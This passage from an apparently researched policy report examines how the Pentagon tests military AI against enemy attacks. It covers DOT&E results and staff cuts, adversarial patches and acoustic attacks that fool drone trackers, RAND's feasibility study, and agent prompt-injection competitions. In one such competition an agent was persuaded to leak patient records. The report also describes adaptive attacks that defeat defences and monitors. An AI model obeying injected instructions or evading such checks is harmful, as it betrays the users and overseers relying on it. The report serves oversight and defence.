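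Auditors would also need costs for each system. In August 2019, the Pentagon's chief information officer told organizations to report AI investments in a yearly budget document on information technology. The department could add a separate entry there for attack tests, retraining and other protection. Many of these costs are inside larger contracts, so auditors would have to sample systems and ask the suppliers how many hours they spent on each task. They should compare money actually spent in the same year.

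Auditors would need access to secret programmes to examine offensive counter-AI work. They could still publish some findings, as GAO did in 2022 when it released a public version of a sensitive report without the protected details. If the Pentagon allowed it, even a combined total for secret counter-AI work would improve on the public record.

Finally, to establish what the money bought, the auditors would have to check which systems had been tested against attacks, what the testers found and whether anyone fixed it. GAO took 18 months to examine the 13 acquisitions in its audit, so a similar audit begun in January 2027 would probably not be published until mid-2028.

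## Is military AI tested against an enemy who attacks it?

The Pentagon tests many weapons against red teams, people who play the enemy and may jam radios or break into networks. In its published summary of fiscal 2025 test results, however, it did not mention any test in which a red team tried to fool an AI model. Some AI systems may have faced such attacks in secret or as part of a larger trial, but there is no public sign that this is routine.

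The results come from operational tests, in which troops of the kind who will use a weapon carry out realistic missions with it against a realistic opponent. Engineers use earlier developmental tests mainly to check that the equipment works as intended. The armed services run most operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans for the most important ones and evaluates the results. It judges whether a unit can complete its mission with the system (effectiveness), whether the system is reliable, safe and usable enough (suitability), and whether it survives attack. For weapons, it also judges lethality.

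### What an attack test would add

In an ordinary operational test of a target classifier, analysts might use it for two weeks on drone footage of a test range while opposing troops park tanks under trees, drape nets over them and move at night. The testers would learn how well the classifier copes with normal concealment, but not with a pattern designed to defeat it, because nobody on the range would have made one.

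To find out how well a military AI system withstands an enemy's attacks, testers would need a red team, and they would have to state how much the team knew about the system. If they report only that attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time, a commander can't tell whether the enemy could do the same.

The red team's methods must also be realistic. The team could paint tarpaulins, build decoys or insert false pictures into a data source that an enemy could plausibly reach. Changing individual pixels in a stored image would be realistic only if the enemy could get into the network that holds it. A pattern that fools the system in the laboratory may fail in dust, at an angle or from 3,000 metres up.

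Finally, testers should measure the effect on the mission as well as on the model. In a hypothetical test with 100 tanks, the classifier normally finds 90 and analysts checking the footage find another five, for a total of 95. Under attack, the classifier finds only 50, but the analysts find 30 of those it missed, for a total of 80. The attack therefore reduces the classifier's count by 40 but the team's by only 15. However, if the same analysts could have found 85 tanks without any software, the unit would have done better to switch the classifier off during the attack. A test that scored only the model would not show how many tanks the analysts recovered or whether the unit would do better without the software.

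Attack tests are harder to interpret statistically than ordinary tests because an enemy will look for an attack that works. If a red team tries to fool an AI with one pattern 30 times under comparable conditions and fails every time, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the pattern works less than about 10 percent of the time. They learn little about other patterns, so a good attack test gives the red team time to study its failures and try again.

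DARPA designed its SABER exercises largely to test military AI against an attacking enemy, but SABER is a research programme and does not decide whether a weapon is ready for troops. The CDAO's red-teaming pilots checked language models for bad medical advice and did not test whether an attack could make a mission fail.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, examined whether the Air Force's main test centre could test AI under operational conditions and against realistic threats. The Air Force was then at an early stage of building modern AI into its systems. The Pentagon has since produced guidance for all the services, including a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems and a DOT&E manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual has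 more force because it sets procedures, while the guidebook offers advice.

The Pentagon therefore has more written guidance than in 2023 and uses far more AI, but there is less evidence that testing on its ranges has changed.

DOT&E's main power is to approve test plans. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it checks whether a plan has users carrying out realistic missions, covers the threats they would face, and uses equipment that represents what the factory will deliver. The plan must also allow a complete assessment of survivability against "relevant kinetic and non-kinetic threats". Kinetic threats are physical strikes such as missiles, and non-kinetic ones include hacking and jamming. An attack on an AI model would be non-kinetic, but the plan would have to cover it only if the programme or DOT&E considered it relevant.

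Plans often fall short of this standard and go ahead anyway. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one of the broader documents that set out a programme's testing, both because there were too few resources to check the simulations the testers would rely on. It commonly approved other plans with conditions. One common problem was a survivability plan that left out parts of the system or some non-kinetic threats. A programme could therefore omit attacks on its AI and still get conditional approval.

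### The results for fiscal 2025

DOT&E published 28 evaluations of individual systems in fiscal 2025. For some systems it did not reach every verdict, so the totals in the table differ.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

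These figures cover all kinds of weapons and military systems, and DOT&E did not give separate totals for those that use AI, so the figures can't show what share of military AI would survive an attack. A ship or radar could also be rated "survivable" without anyone having tried to fool its software.

Four of the other six systems were not survivable and two were partially survivable, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. This is some evidence about AI, since an intruder in a network may be able to steal a model or poison its data. DOT&E wrote that testers used cyber threats more often than the other non-kinetic kinds, which it listed as electromagnetic spectrum threats, such as jamming, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not list attacks on AI as a category.

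The rise from 30 to 50 percent may not reflect improvement, because the 50 percent figure covers only 12 systems. If the true rate had stayed at 30 percent, chance would produce six or more survivable systems out of 12 about one time in eight. DOT&E also examines different systems from year to year, so the rise may only mean that it examined easier cases.

In 10 of the 28 reports, DOT&E did not have enough data to fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability. These reports drew on early fielding and early operational testing, and DOT&E could comment only on progress. In eight reports, it had not planned to judge one or more of these qualities because an earlier report had covered them or they were outside the scope. The missing data are not evidence about AI in particular, but they show that troops can receive a system before DOT&E can tell them how well it works. The January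 2026 AI strategy pushes for even faster delivery.

DOT&E also judged the quality of the testing itself. It found the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four, which is similar to earlier years. Some of the reasons are especially important for AI:

- Troops received some systems before any operational test.
- The version that testers examined did not always represent the one in the field. A supplier can change an AI model's behaviour by retraining it, even if the camera, the drone and the screen all stay the same. Hegseth wants suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of public release, so a test result could soon describe a model that nobody uses any more.
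- Testers could not attack some networks and subsystems because these were off-limits to cyber testing. If one of them held the training data, a red team could not try to poison it.

DOT&E recommends that testers assess the cybersecurity of supply chains and of "software factories", the shared facilities where teams write and update military software, and that they keep collecting cyber data after a system enters service. It did not write these recommendations specifically for AI, but both would give testers a chance to notice that someone had tampered with a model between updates.

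### A report on AI survivability

In its annual report, DOT&E lists "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability" among the tasks it completed for Congress in fiscal 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the work. The list gives only the title and the word "Complete", so it is unclear whether DOT&E attacked any AI systems, reviewed how others do so, or set out a plan.

No public copy could be found. In July 2026, DOT&E's *Publications* page had two 2022 reports on digital technologies and simulation-related testing, and material from a 2023 workshop on testing AI and autonomy, but nothing on AI survivability. The committee may have a classified report, or an unclassified one that DOT&E never posted. The request for the report shows that senators saw AI survivability as a separate problem more than a year before the 2026 defence act's deadline for the Pentagon to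 review its AI security practices.

### What the test ranges need

Testers rarely have real enemy weapons, so they use equipment or software that imitates them, called surrogates. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, lists the surrogates and facilities that American ranges lack. They include aircraft that can imitate modern enemy fighters, a mobile target that behaves like a diesel-electric submarine, better jammers, and hypersonic targets. The list does not include a surrogate for an attack on an AI model.

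The closest item is DOT&E's request for movable shells that look like enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys, so that ranges can imitate an enemy's air defences. A red team could make a useful start by using the same shells to test a target classifier, but typical camouflage would test only how the classifier handles ordinary concealment. The team would still have to design coatings or decoys specifically to fool that classifier.

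Elsewhere in the chapter, DOT&E says it wants more staff skilled in data analysis and software integration to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also wants cyber testers to learn how attackers and defenders use machine learning. This concerns AI as a hacking tool more than attacks on AI. For autonomous systems, it recommends a simulated range where testers can connect real hardware and software to a virtual battlefield. Such a range could host attacks on a drone's vision system, although DOT&E did not propose this. In another part of the annual report, DOT&E describes a project intended to use AI to find cyber weaknesses in complex military software.

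The missing surrogate is only weak evidence of neglect. DOT&E's list is mostly about expensive things, such as ships, aircraft and airspace, whereas an attack on a classifier might need only a laptop, a printer and the free attack library that Bastian demonstrated. The shortage of skilled people is probably a bigger obstacle. DOT&E wrote that the Pentagon needs more cyber red teams and must fully staff and train them. It also planned to study which skills, including those in emerging technology, the testing workforce lacked after recent cuts.

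### Cuts to the testing office

DOT&E lost many of its staff in those cuts. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reorganize, drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and reduce its civilian workforce. GAO examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing*, an audit published on 30 June 2026. The table, from GAO's analysis, shows the number of authorized civilian posts in each area.

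| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts of the same audit give a larger starting figure. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. GAO's table may leave out posts in units that the Pentagon abolished, but that would not fully explain the difference. The cut to 30 posts was a reduction of 66 percent from the lower starting figure, or 76 percent from the higher one. By January 2026 the office had recovered about half of the 89 posts.

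The Pentagon abolished a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Such a unit would normally cover AI, so its loss probably made it harder for DOT&E to develop tests for AI. But the cyber assessment programme was back to nine of its original ten posts by January. Its staff are the most likely to have the skills to attack a model, although breaking into a network takes different skills from fooling a classifier.

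The oversight list, which names the programmes whose testing DOT&E supervises, also shrank. It held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. This did not fully make up for the lost staff, since GAO's figures imply that the office went from about 3.0 programmes per civilian post to 3.8, if the list still stood at 173 in January 2026. The office had also lost its outside analysts, at least for a time.

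GAO found that some programmes had left the list because they had finished testing, ended or merged. DOT&E also combined entries and decided that some programmes no longer needed its oversight. The shorter list therefore does not mean that 92 weapons went untested. The armed services can still test the programmes that DOT&E stopped overseeing, but without an independent office to approve the plan and report the result to Congress. The testers may then answer to the service that wants to buy the weapon.

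*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the number of programmes whose operational testing DOT&E oversees fell from 251 to 152. GAO's larger numbers also include programmes that DOT&E supervises only for live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a system or fire its weapons at realistic targets.

### GAO's reading and the Pentagon's reasons

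GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing. It relied largely on evidence from the office's action officers, who each follow a set of weapons programmes. They said they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to have undocumented shortfalls when they reached troops. Military Times reported that they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare in particular. The officers had an interest in describing their office as understaffed, but other effects are easier to verify. DOT&E lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and it lost some of its secure space for classified programmes.

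GAO said the cuts raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with hidden flaws, but it did not describe a case where this had happened. It also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

Hegseth gave efficiency and speed as his reasons. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office, which slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, which is most of the $348.7 million in the Pentagon's operational testing account for 2025. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, he said "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle" and described the wider policy as accepting more risk in buying weapons to lower the risk in operations.

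A drone that arrives two years late protects nobody in the meantime, and separate rounds of testing by the contractor, the engineers and the troops can repeat the same work. For similar reasons, DOT&E's leadership argued in its annual report for combining these tests and using data from a weapon's whole life. This could suit AI well, because one large test before fielding provides little information about a model that changes every month. But combined testing gives little protection against attack unless it includes a red team, which requires skilled staff.

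The Pentagon has not published an analysis to support the cuts. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days from the enactment of the 2026 appropriations law to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but in May 2026 the report had still not been delivered. In June 2026 GAO noted that the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. The 2026 defence act requires the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, according to an August letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

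In December 2025, a GAO audit that did not focus on AI had already found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. GAO made 13 recommendations, including test plans that repeat in cycles and a way for users to keep giving feedback. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter, it had not yet carried out any of the 13.

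Repeated testing would be particularly useful for AI. A red team that finds a weakness in March could try the same attack on the April version, and users could report odd mistakes that testers missed. An attack test late in development is much less useful, because the supplier may have already chosen the model and training data, and the contract may not require it to change either.

### Which AI systems does DOT&E oversee?

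DOT&E puts a programme on its list if it is expensive enough to count as a major programme, if Congress or Pentagon leaders take a strong interest in it, or if it provides or enables a critical ability to fight. A programme does not qualify just because it contains AI, so a cheap classifier that selects targets could stay off the list.

The annual report has chapters on individual programmes, including some that could plausibly use AI. Among these are the Navy's MQ-4C Triton surveillance drone and MQ-25 Stingray refuelling drone, the Army's air-launched drones, and the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System, which connects sensors to commanders. Their inclusion does not mean that anyone attacked an AI model in these systems, or even that every system uses one.

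Neither the Maven Smart System nor GenAI.mil has a chapter in the report. They could still be on the list, which had 173 entries, because the report has fewer than 90 programme chapters. Maven seems to qualify because it is expensive and commands use it in operations. GenAI.mil has a weaker case because it is mostly an office tool.

The Joint Fires Network has had more attention. DOT&E sent the Senate Appropriations Committee two reports on it in fiscal 2025, at the committee's request. It is unclear whether either report covered false data or attacks on AI. The reports show that Congress can have DOT&E examine a particular command system, so Congress could also ask it to test Maven under attack.

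That route depends partly on the director. Before the confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee for the post, senators asked her to describe the job in writing. She replied that the director ensures that defence systems are "thoroughly assessed", including for survivability. Her answer described the office's duties in general and did not commit it to attack tests of AI. At the hearing, according to POGO, she declined to promise that DOT&E would keep honouring requests from Congress to oversee particular programmes.

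Many newer systems may never be considered for oversight. The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast route for prototypes and for equipment that the services want in the field within a few years. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers worried that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests for major programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly including these efforts in DOT&E's duties.

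AI is even easier to overlook. A command that buys software from its operating account, as many do, may not create an acquisition programme that could be added to a list. Its staff could still ask for an attack test, but they would have to know they needed one, find a red team and pay for it.

### Less public information

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. According to OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into profiles of American weapons' weaknesses. Henninger led the removal, according to the entry.

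The concern is reasonable in principle, because a language model can quickly read thousands of pages and connect a radar's fault in one report with a missile's fault in another. But the files had been public for years, so an interested government probably had copies already. While making its own archive, POGO found that on 17 August many of the files were still on the same website, available to anyone who knew the address.

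Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). They pointed out that the law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* says that the Pentagon had also withdrawn the reports for a time after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but that journalists could still get paper copies.

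The change also affects the oversight list. In May 2026 DOT&E approved a version for public release, but by August the link on its website led to a list that only people with a military access card could open. Outsiders can still consult the older lists in POGO's archive, but they can no longer check the current one to see whether Maven or any other AI system has been added or removed.

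## How easily can such systems be fooled in experiments?

Researchers who know how an image-recognition model works can usually make it miss a vehicle or aircraft in a stored picture. They succeed less often with printed patterns outdoors, and often fail when they know nothing about the model. Language models are easier targets because an attacker can easily try many wordings. None of the experiments below used a complete military system with several sensors and a trained operator, so their results can't be used to estimate how often systems in the field would fail.

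### Patterns that hide vehicles and aircraft

Early work on aerial images was done digitally. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) designed coloured patches to hide aircraft from a detector, a program that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. The team, which included a member of the Dutch defence ministry, had full knowledge of the detector and pasted the patches into satellite and aerial images. They measured the detector's performance by average precision, which rises when it finds more real aircraft and raises fewer false alarms.

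A patch with a designed pattern, one-fifth the width and length of the box around the aircraft, cut the score to 5.6 percent. Part of that drop came from covering the aircraft, since a random-noise patch of the same size cut the score to 52.3 percent. Halving the patches' width and length raised the scores to 37.8 percent for the designed pattern and 94.0 percent for noise. Patches beside the aircraft were much less effective.

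Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect but did not try one. Du, Chen and colleagues tested printed patches in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They placed the patches on or around three cars and filmed from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. They too had full knowledge of the detector, and they had designed the patches using pictures of the same street and car park. The patches cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 25 to 85 percent, depending on the car and the conditions.

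Lower confidence does not always hide the car. Suppose a detector marks anything that scores above 0.5. If a car normally scores 0.9, the detector would still mark it after a 25 percent cut, but not after an 85 percent cut. Strips around the car worked better than roof patches in the digital test but worse in the outdoor test.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) adds only digital results to these findings. In the digital tests, a roof patch cut the detector's average precision from 56.2 to 6.0 percent, and a random pattern cut it to 20.0 percent. Woo and Lee credit their table of outdoor results to Du and colleagues, and the numbers of video frames are identical, so the two papers provide one set of outdoor evidence.

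Newer work tries to make the patterns harder for people to notice, since a garish patch could help an analyst spot a truck that the software had missed. *VFACamou* (2026) presents camouflage clothing meant to fool both human observers and drone-mounted detectors, and reports lower detection rates on eight detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports vehicle patterns that also fooled detectors they were not designed for, but its method does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewing angle. The real-world test in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale, which would be much easier to disguise than a muddy tank seen from a moving drone.

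### Drones that follow the wrong thing

The most realistic recent experiments attacked commercial drones in flight. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) targeted drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone maintains its distance by keeping the box around the person the same size in the camera image. A pattern printed on an umbrella made the tracking software shrink the box, so the drone reacted as if the person were moving away and flew closer.

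They tested three consumer drones without any knowledge of the tracking software, flying each one ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on six flights and within 6 metres on three, but never came close enough to crash. The other two drones, which are lighter and follow at about 2 metres, reached crashing distance on six and eight flights.

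Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 percent. Only one of the umbrella patterns fooled the drones, so an attacker using a different one would have failed. Xie and colleagues also report success rates of 100 percent when the attacker had full knowledge of the software, but in those tests a researcher carried the drone by hand, and some trials started inside the 9 metres that counted as capture range.

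*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on a drone using sound. A drone's camera usually hangs in a gimbal, a motorized mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. Sound at the right frequency disturbs the gyroscope, so the gimbal corrects for movement that isn't happening and the picture drifts. If the drift has the right direction and timing, the tracking software switches from its target to another person nearby.

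The researchers tried this on a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres, again without knowledge of its tracking software. The drone switched targets in 60 percent of trials, and switched or lost its target in 80 percent. The paper's headline figure of 95.5 percent is higher because it also includes bench trials.

For the attack, the team practised on an identical gimbal, used sensors to follow the scene, and fixed a sound-making device to the drone itself. A separate speaker also worked in bench tests, but only from about 10 centimetres away. A saboteur with access to a drone during maintenance could meet these conditions much more easily than a soldier being chased by one.

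Neither team tested a drone that also used radar or a thermal camera, which might have kept tracking the right target. An operator could also take over, but there may be little time. During one umbrella attack, the DJI drone was moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover 12 metres in just over two seconds.

### RAND's case that hiding from AI is hard

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation report, examined whether such attacks would be practical in war. It imagined an American force looking for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI would search each feed, and people would check what it found. The report concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were less dangerous to the Pentagon than academic papers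 implied. An enemy would need to know a lot about the AI and would struggle to get the attack in front of the sensor, and simpler tricks often worked better.

To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, researchers attacked a simple classifier trained on small pictures of everyday things. Before the attack, it labelled 73 percent of the pictures correctly.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
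|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's learned numbers | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Secrecy therefore helped the defender by only 10 percentage points, which is weak support for the claim that attackers need a lot of knowledge. But ignorance was less of a handicap in the test than it would be in war. The pictures were so alike that the attacker could probably build a good stand-in for the real model. The attacker could also change every pixel, which an enemy outside the network can't do.

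RAND's evidence on delivering an attack is stronger. The team attached printed patches to a Jeep, placed others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had full knowledge of the three target detectors. On the computer, the patches cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they confused the detectors at lower heights but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy might need patches at least the size of football fields to hide something from aircraft much farther away.

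The tests of simpler tricks used software that correctly identified speakers in Mandarin recordings 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack that adds static too faint to notice reduced this to 70 percent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. This comparison favours the simple tricks, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool speech transcription, not speaker identification. On transcription it can succeed every time, but only if the attacker has full knowledge of the software and can feed the sound file directly to it. The attack failed when the sound was played into a microphone and sent by radio.

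For radar, the researchers simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles. The detector's average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent, then recovered to 56 percent after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they might lead the searching force to look more closely.

### Does RAND's judgment still hold?

The height limit of 30 metres depends on the camera, the patch and the detector. Du and colleagues had already weakened a detector's confidence from 40 and 60 metres with a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. RAND's argument remains convincing for distant surveillance, but it is weaker for small drones that approach their targets. In the umbrella experiments, the researchers focused mainly on distances below 20 metres, where the camera captures the pattern clearly.

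Zhang and colleagues also argued that video makes the searcher harder to fool. If an attack worked on 99 percent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still give a correct detection every 3.3 seconds, often enough for good software to track the vehicle. But this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. Successive frames look almost the same, so a patch that hides a vehicle in one will often hide it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

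Human review gives less protection against hidden vehicles than it might seem to. In RAND's scenario, people check only what the AI has flagged, so they never see a vehicle it missed. Adhikari and colleagues designed their attack to exploit the same weakness. Reviewers are much more likely to spot a decoy, because the software flags it for them. To catch hidden vehicles, someone would also have to check samples of the footage the AI didn't flag.

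Using several sensors is probably the strongest protection in RAND's scenario, since a printed patch does not fool radar. The researchers did not test this by attacking a combined system, and they warned that a simple majority vote between sensors could fail. Their example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser range-finder, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. No one had attacked the car, so the crash illustrates how sensor systems can fail but doesn't show how often an enemy could make them fail.

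RAND studied only attacks that hide objects. It left out decoys, which the PLA practised using at Zhurihe, and attacks through a computer network. Network attacks may be more practical. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), drawing partly on RAND's study, agrees that attacks developed in academic research may fail in real situations. But it adds that hacking the AI part of a system is often easier for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

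Zhang and colleagues pointed out that an intruder inside the network could do more destructive things than alter pictures. An enemy may still prefer a subtle change. If a classifier crashes, its owner will go back to using analysts, but an owner who hasn't noticed that it misses one type of launcher will keep trusting it.

### Language models and agents

An attacker can fool a language model with text alone. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which participants attacked 22 AI agents for money on an online platform, the Gray Swan Arena. The competition used 44 invented but realistic work settings. In one example, an attacker persuaded a medical assistant over several messages to look up and reveal another patient's records.

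Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3.3 percent, made an agent break its rules. If every attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The organizers found that nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The participants did not need to see inside the models, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

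For a system such as GenAI.mil, the main difference is access. An outsider normally can't type into it or read its answers, so he would have to hide instructions in a document and hope that a staff member gave it to the model. But he could rehearse first, because the platform uses commercial models whose makers sell the same or similar ones to the public. He would not know how the Pentagon had configured its version or which filters it used, and he might get only one try.

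The harm also depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only summarizes documents, a successful attack may produce a misleading summary that a careful reader can check against the original. An agent that can search files and send messages could leak information before anyone reads its answer. The competition tested models from early 2025, which their makers have since replaced, so its success rates don't measure the models that Pentagon staff use now.

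Research on military language models is less developed. In *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) considered a model that several allies train together, each on its own secret data, by sharing updates to the model instead of the data. They warned that an attacker could extract secrets with repeated questions, or that a dishonest ally could spread false information through its updates, which would count as poisoning as defined here. The paper describes possible threats and countermeasures but contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

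### Decoys, tyres and jammers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides examples of deception outside experiments, but it is usually hard to tell whether AI or people were fooled. Both sides use decoys, and some of these draw fire. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest makes imitation guns and radars, and has said that Russian forces destroyed many of them. The company has an interest in reporting success, and even if its claim is accurate, a human pilot watching a drone's video may have picked the targets.

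Russia's use of car tyres is a clearer attempt to confuse software. In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize it as a plane. This suggests that the cheap trick can work, but does not establish that any weapon missed a bomber because of it. Ukrainian drones reached bombers with tyres on their wings in June 2025, but people flew those drones by remote control for at least part of the attack, so the raid is weak evidence of whether tyres fool software.

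Jamming disrupts a drone's radio link but does not fool its AI. Drone makers have added AI guidance for the last part of the flight largely to get around jamming, because a drone that has already locked onto a target can continue without the link. A maker's claim that its guidance resists jamming is therefore not evidence of whether a decoy or a painted pattern would fool it.

The public evidence from Ukraine suggests that deception is cheap and common, but it can't show how often deception works against AI. That would require battlefield records, which are missing, of what the software marked, what the pilot saw, and who chose the target.

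### Can defences stop an attacker who adapts?

Many defences look good until they are tested against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and redesigns the attack to get past it. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella against published programs that monitor a tracker for suspicious behaviour. One, PercepGuard, checks whether the box around a person moves and changes shape as it should. Another, VOGUES, also checks the person's posture and compares the tracker with a separate detector. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, averaged over four tracking models.

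| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack that ignored the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed to evade the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

After the patterns were redesigned to evade the defences, PercepGuard missed almost every attack. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. In most cases, the redesigned patterns shrank the box about as well as the originals. The tests used recorded video and gave the attacker full knowledge of the tracking model, so they were harder on the defences than an attack on an unfamiliar drone would be.

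The same thing has happened with language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. The researchers got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, using automated searches and human attackers who adjusted to each defence. They had more time and computing power than many real attackers would, but a state's intelligence service could match them.

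Retraining works well against a known attack, as RAND's radar test showed. Zhang and colleagues argued that an enemy could use such an attack only once if the defender discovered it, because the defender could easily update the model with examples of it. But an attack is hard to discover when it is meant to make the software report nothing. The enemy can also change the pattern, which may take less time than the defender needs to collect examples, retrain the model and get the new version to every unit.

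Other defences also have drawbacks. RAND tried splitting the training data among three models, so that the defender could switch to a spare if an enemy stole the one in use. Each model was trained on less data, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the model made attacks much less effective, but it also reduced the model's normal accuracy by about 20 percent. The team did not test what would happen once the enemy learned about the scrambling.

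Hardware changes can help against particular attacks. Li and colleagues found in simulation that sound attacks worked less well when the camera took 60 pictures a second instead of 30, because the view moved less between pictures. Insulating the gyroscope from sound would deal with the cause but require redesigning the gimbal. More sophisticated tracking software did not help. Trackers that also compared the target's appearance often switched to the wrong person more readily than simpler trackers, which were more likely to lose the target.

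Some defences mathematically guarantee that no change within stated limits, such as a patch below a certain size, can alter a model's answer. An adaptive attacker can't break this guarantee but can get around it with a larger patch or a different kind of attack. Xie and colleagues knew of no guaranteed defence for the kind of tracking software they attacked, because most work on such defences protects programs that only sort pictures into categories.

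No general defence has proved reliable against a skilled attacker who knows about it and can keep trying. Defenders can still make attacks harder by keeping the model's details secret, limiting how often outsiders can query it, and checking its answers against a different kind of sensor. They can also limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, an agent with no means of sending messages can't email a secret file, whatever instructions an enemy has hidden in the documents it reads.

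## Why does counter-AI tend to lag?

The Pentagon may have done so little to protect its AI partly because no defence stops a determined attacker. That can't be the whole reason, because the Pentagon could still pay for more research and attack tests. There are at least five other explanations, one of which applies only to attacking an enemy's AI. Few people have studied the causes of the lag directly, so most of the evidence comes from how the Pentagon buys weapons in general.

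### Managers leave before the attack comes

A programme manager is responsible for a system's cost, schedule and performance. Hardening adds cost and delay now, but most of the benefit comes after someone else has taken over the job.

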